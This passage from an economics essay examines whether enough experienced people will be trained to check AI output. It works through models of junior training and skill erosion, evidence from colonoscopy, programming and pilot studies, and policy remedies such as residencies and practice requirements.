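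They could then compare the pay of people who mostly check with that of people who mostly produce, both where errors are costly and where they are not. If costly failure raises the value of oversight, the extra pay for checking should be larger where errors are costly. If pay within each of the four groups typically differs from the group's average by half, detecting a five-percentage-point difference in that extra pay would take about 3,100 people per group, or roughly 12,500 in all, far fewer than ADP already has in its records.

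Upwork could run a rougher version with data it probably has. Siddiq and Zhang gave legal translation an exposure score of 0.8, the highest on the platform and the same as other translation services, but a mistranslated contract can cost far more than a mistranslated slogan. If rates for legal translation have held up better than rates for other translation since 2022, that would be decent evidence that failure cost matters even where AI can do just as much of the work. The comparison would need the rates clients agreed to at the time, because the study has only the rates freelancers posted in March 2026.

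## Whether enough people will be able to oversee

The young people whom firms no longer hire for office jobs exposed to automation would have become the experienced overseers of the 2030s and 2040s. Firms may therefore train fewer overseers just as they need more, which would make oversight scarce.

Some evidence suggests that employers want more judgement. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates work into execution (producing a first version of something) and evaluation (judging whether it is right). Between 2019 and 2025, white-collar occupations that involved more judging, inspecting and coaching grew faster, by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in such work. AI may have little to do with this, since occupations heavy in execution had been growing more slowly than others since 2012.

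### The missing junior loop

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu treat human experience as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. Schooling and practice fill the tank, and it drains as knowledge fades. Juniors get their practice by doing routine work, so a firm that automates the routine work also cuts off the inflow. They call this the "missing junior loop". In their equation, the stock of experience S changes each year by

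δ × E^γ × P^(1 − γ) − d × S

where E is the time people spend on schooling, P is the time they spend practising, δ is how fast they learn, and d is the share of experience they lose each year. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much schooling matters compared with practice. The stock stops changing when the inflow equals the loss, which gives a steady state of

S* = (δ ÷ d) × E^γ × P^(1 − γ)

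Suppose schooling and practice weigh equally, so γ is 0.5, and automation cuts practice by 75%. The last term falls to the square root of 0.25, which is 0.5, so the stock of experience halves. People would need four times as much schooling to make up for the lost practice. The stock would fall by only 24% if schooling mattered more (γ = 0.8), and by 67% if practice did (γ = 0.2).

Simulated practice can replace real practice, but each simulated hour counts in the equation only in proportion to its realism. A junior who used to practise for 20 hours a week and now gets five needs 15 hours a week in a perfect simulator to make up the difference, or 30 in one that teaches half as well as real work. She also earned a wage for the original 20 hours, whereas someone has to pay for the simulator.

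In the cost formula that Catalini, Hui and Wu use, a checker with half the experience costs twice as much per check if her pay stays the same. Buyers who were only just willing to pay for checks would stop buying them, so a shortage of experience could reduce oversight without raising the average overseer's pay.

The equation assumes that checking machine output adds nothing to the stock of experience, so a junior who spends five years correcting AI drafts learns no more than one who doesn't work at all. That can't be quite right, and the size of the error matters a good deal. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests that call centres could rebuild their career ladder around this kind of work. A new employee would start by answering calls, then take the ones the software can't handle, then evaluate the software's conversations, then design them, and finally supervise the operation.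 It is still unclear whether firms will pay for such a ladder or just hire fewer juniors and hope to find senior judgement elsewhere.

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is mildly discouraging. Programming skill helped people find the AI's hidden errors, but experience with AI agents didn't measurably help. The sample was small, but the result weakly suggests that people learn to check code by writing it.

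### How long a shortage would take to appear

In Gan's model, the number of senior evaluators depends on how many novices started years earlier, so a fall in hiring has no effect on it until the smaller cohorts would have become senior. The number then falls slowly. In Gan's illustration, about 3.3% of seniors leave each year, roughly what a 30-year career implies, and half of the eventual decline takes about 21 years.

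If firms halved their intake of juniors from 2023 on and juniors took ten years to become seniors, the number of seniors would not change until 2033. It would be about 14% lower by 2043 and eventually 50% lower. Gan could not test this because the data end in 2025. A test of whether younger workers in execution-heavy jobs had already lost ground found no evidence that they had.

The amount of work to check can grow much sooner. Suppose software can check 20% of a firm's output and people have time for half of the rest, so 60% is checked. If output doubles and the number of checkers stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. If the number of checkers then halves, it falls to 30%.

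Academic reviewing is a small real-world example. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have grown quickly, and organisers have still found about four reviews for each paper since 2021. But reviewing is under strain in ways that the number of reviews doesn't show. Gan found that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and that reviewers say they are less confident in them.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is too early to blame AI for the fall in junior hiring, which may owe more to remote work. The supply of future overseers shrinks either way, but if remote work is the cause, having juniors work in person with seniors might help more than restricting AI.

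### Why firms train too few people

The economist Gary Becker explained why a firm often won't train experts even when it expects a shortage of them. Suppose a bank spends $200,000 teaching an analyst skills that make her worth $60,000 a year more to any bank. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her the extra $60,000, so the first bank must either match the offer or lose her, and either way it recovers none of the $200,000.

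Employers have traditionally covered the cost of training juniors with revenue from the work they did while learning. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400–600 an hour. If AI takes over 500 hours of that work a year, the firm loses about $250,000 of the revenue that used to pay for her training.

In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) work out when the training bargain survives. AI raises the level of skill at which a trainee becomes useful, because she must be able to do more than the software does alone. It may also raise the output of a fully trained expert. Training is at least as profitable for the firm as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to beat the AI.

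A simplified version of the model shows where e comes from. A trainee can produce X₀ a year at first and X₁ once fully trained. She has no money to pay for lessons, so she works for her living costs, and the firm keeps the rest of what she produces. It teaches her just fast enough to make staying worthwhile, which means that her output has to grow at the interest rate, r. Training then lasts ln(X₁ ÷ X₀) ÷ r years, and the firm's earnings, valued at the start, are

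X₀ × ln(X₁ ÷ X₀) ÷ r

A complete beginner stays at the firm for a long time but produces little, while one who is taught a lot at once produces more but leaves sooner. The firm does best when X₁ is e times X₀.

Suppose the interest rate is 10% and a fully trained lawyer produces $272,000 a year. The firm would start her at $100,000, train her for ten years and earn $1 million. (Ten years on living costs is harsher than any real law firm, because real firms compete for trainees.)

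| What AI produces alone, per year | What a trained lawyer produces, per year | Length of training | What the firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | $272,000 | 10 years | $1,000,000 |
| $200,000 | $272,000 | 3.1 years | $615,000 |
| $250,000 | $272,000 | 10 months | $211,000 |
| $200,000 | $544,000 | 10 years | $2,000,000 |

If recruiting and supervising a trainee costs $500,000, the firm stops training lawyers between the second and third rows. In the last row, AI has also doubled the expert's output, and training is more profitable than in any earlier row. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) quotes Rayo describing this as a race between the two effects.

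Oversight depends a lot on what the firm can charge for. A radiologist's advantage over good software lies mostly in the few tumours that the software misses. A hospital would value her check of a "normal" X-ray at about $620 if it counted the patient's whole loss, but at $6.20 if it counted only its own legal bills. The gap between floor and ceiling would be wide in the first case, but there would be hardly any gap in the second, so a hospital that counted only its legal bills would stop training radiologists for this work long before patients stopped needing them.

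### Who the juniors learn from

Young people may also learn less even if the number of junior jobs doesn't fall. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models novices who learn by working beside an expert and end up about as skilled as that expert. Novices compete to work for the best experts. Wages can't fall below zero, and novices can't borrow to pay for a place because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. They can therefore offer experts only their labour, which automation makes less useful.

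Suppose 25 excellent partners each employ four novices. AI lets each of them manage with two, and the other 50 novices find jobs with partners who are 60% as good. Total output rises because the weaker partners can now take on more work. But the next generation of partners will be only 80% as good on average, and they will train the generation after them. In Ide's model, automation can therefore raise output immediately but slow growth permanently.

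The effect reverses if AI saves the best partners enough supervision time to take on twice as many cases, with two novices on each. All 100 novices would then work for them again. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the pessimistic version better, though that evidence is partly anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. Researchers would miss all of this in hiring statistics unless they tracked where young people went and whom they worked for.

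A shortage of senior workers may also push automation further up the career ladder, because scarce reviewers are expensive and firms gain more by replacing them. Automation spreads upwards in a model Gaur published in November 2026, but workers' choice of first job softens the effect. As senior pay rises, more young people should accept a poorly paid junior job to reach a senior one, and their low pay makes them cheaper relative to the software.

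Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, model an economy in which workers learn from the tasks they do and some become managers. In this model, cheaper automation can either lead people to learn more or trap the economy at a low level of skill.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

These models assume that people who practise less get worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 Polish study of 19 experienced doctors and 1,443 colonoscopies done without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the software. Once they were using it routinely, the rate among patients they examined without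 it was 22.4%.

If a checker loses a fifth of her ability to spot problems, her checks lose a fifth of their value before costs. But the study only compared one period with another, so different patients, a heavier workload or other changes over those months could explain some of the fall. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal that needs confirming.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without the software, then with it, then without it again, and measured the share in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

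| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences in patients between phases, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference between the first and last phases in either group. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the software but kept none of the gain afterwards.

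The trial's results are consistent with a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error extends down to a detection rate of about 23%, five points below their starting rate. The two studies also used different measures. In an earlier trial, about half of the extra detections from the software were adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, most of which the Norwegian measure excludes.

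Three of the less experienced doctors did only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. They found polyps in 18% of those, down from 25% before AI, while the other four went from 37% to 39%. These numbers are far too small to prove anything, but they mean we can learn little from the average about people who used AI and then hardly practised. The study had no comparison group of trainees who never used the software, so nobody knows how much the seven would have improved over the same two years without it.

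### Programmers learning something new

When AI is available, learning a skill may be a bigger problem than keeping one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial Anthropic published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete coding tasks with a software library they had never used. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

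The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people need to check an AI's code. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain ideas tended to score 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But people chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The trial was also small, lasted about an hour and tested people immediately afterwards, so it can't show what happens over a career, in which a programmer might learn the same library many times. Anthropic sells AI for coding, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

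### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their experience suggests that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator using different amounts of automation. The pilots' handling of the controls and scanning of the instruments were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had much more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

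The study tested only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began to rely on automation, so it can't show how much they had lost. Still, it casts some doubt on the idea that people keep their judgement while machines do the routine work. Though the pilots seldom flew by hand, they kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that overseers depend on. Those who kept their minds on the flight while the autopilot was flying seem to have kept more of their thinking skills, which fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who only watch.

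### Why the supply might recover

Shortages usually raise pay, and higher pay attracts people, but slowly in jobs that need long training. Gan estimates that if twice as many people started training as radiologists this year and every year after, the first of them would qualify in five or six years, and ten years after that there would be about 28% more radiologists. Overseers who already have the skill could therefore earn high pay for a decade or more. People also tend to choose careers based on current pay, so too many may arrive at once, after the software has improved.

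Some of the new overseers may not need the old kind of training. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models firms that record what their senior staff know and build it into AI. Junior hiring falls first. Later the firms need fewer seniors, and juniors make up a growing share of the remaining staff, doing harder work than juniors used to do. The total number of juniors recovers only where AI's abilities grow faster than the juniors' own productivity. In this model, firms don't run out of overseers, but the overseers are younger and presumably lower paid. These predictions are still untested.

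AI can also teach. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect it to generate realistic practice cases suited to each learner, which might let people gain experience faster than they did on the job. The results for programmers who asked for explanations suggest that this is possible. The Norwegian trainees worked beside good software for months and kept none of the improvement, which suggests that such learning doesn't happen by itself. The colonoscopy software marked growths without explaining them, so it was hardly designed to teach.

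Aviation shows that people can keep up a skill they almost never use. An American airline pilot can't fly passengers unless she has made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, either in an aircraft or in a simulator. Regular simulator checks also test pilots on engine failures that most of them will never face in service. If this costs an airline $10,000 a year per pilot, that is about 3.5% of a pilot's average pay, which is small compared with the loss of a $2 billion aircraft full of people.

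People can train on a simulator only if someone knows the right answer. Engineers know how a 747 behaves when an engine fails, so they can simulate it. Hospitals have old scans and records of which patients turned out to have cancer, and British mammogram readers already test themselves on difficult past cases in a national scheme called PERFORMS. A simulator for corporate strategy is much harder to imagine, because companies seldom find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Work whose results take a long time to become clear is the hardest to check, and probably also the hardest to simulate.

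### Who should pay for the practice

| Remedy | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower pay for some years after training | The trainee | She may leave before the firm recovers its costs |
| Required flying hours, cases or exams before a licence | Mostly the trainee | Shuts out people who can't afford them |
| Required practice without AI | The employer, then its customers | Customers may get slower or worse work during practice |
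| Paid residencies | Taxpayers | Someone has to guess how many experts the country will need |
| A subsidy funded by a tax on automation profits | Firms that automate | Hard to separate automation profits from other profits |

One option in Kellogg Insight's article is for a trainee to pay for her own training by agreeing to work for less afterwards. This gets round Becker's problem only if she can't break the agreement. Many American airline pilots instead accept low pay while they build up the 1,500 hours they need, working as flight instructors, so one cohort of juniors trains the next. The 1,500-hour rule preserves these entry-level jobs, but it also keeps out people who can't live on an instructor's pay.

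Occasional practice without AI reduces output only slightly. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans an hour unaided and 40 with software. If she spends a tenth of her time without it, she reads 38 an hour on average, a loss of 5%. Even if the software made her ten times as fast, the loss would be only 9%. But a hospital that did this alone would read fewer scans and might then lose its better-trained radiologists to a hospital that didn't. A rule covering every hospital removes that disadvantage, as the 90-day rule does for airlines. Reading old scans with known results would be safer than unaided work on real patients, because software now catches things that the doctor would miss.

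Residencies suit work where the harm from a mistake falls on people who don't pay for the check. Medicare already covers much of the cost of training American doctors. If five years of residency cost $750,000, and the new radiologist read "normal" scans that would otherwise go unread, she would need about 1,200 readings at $620 each to repay the cost, which is under two weeks' work at 36,000 readings a year. If a hospital counted only its own legal bills, she would never repay the cost, which is a good reason for taxpayers to fund the training.

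Afrouzi and colleagues favour combining a tax on the profits from automation with a subsidy. The tax falls on the firms that remove the practice through which workers become experts. But it also discourages automation in work that will never need experts, such as writing product descriptions, so a tax limited to occupations where failure is costly might do less damage.

No government knows whether it will still need these experts in 2045. If software becomes better than any radiologist at every kind of scan, the money spent training the last few cohorts will have brought little benefit. But training one radiologist too many wastes about $750,000, while a shortage takes at least five years to correct and may leave few experienced people to teach. Where a failure could kill people, it seems sensible to train somewhat more overseers than the forecasts call for.

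Training more people would also make them less scarce. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's pay formula, with λ at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, if there were 28% more radiologists, each would earn about 39% less. Their pay would fall because there were enough of them, and hospitals could then afford to have people check more of the scans.
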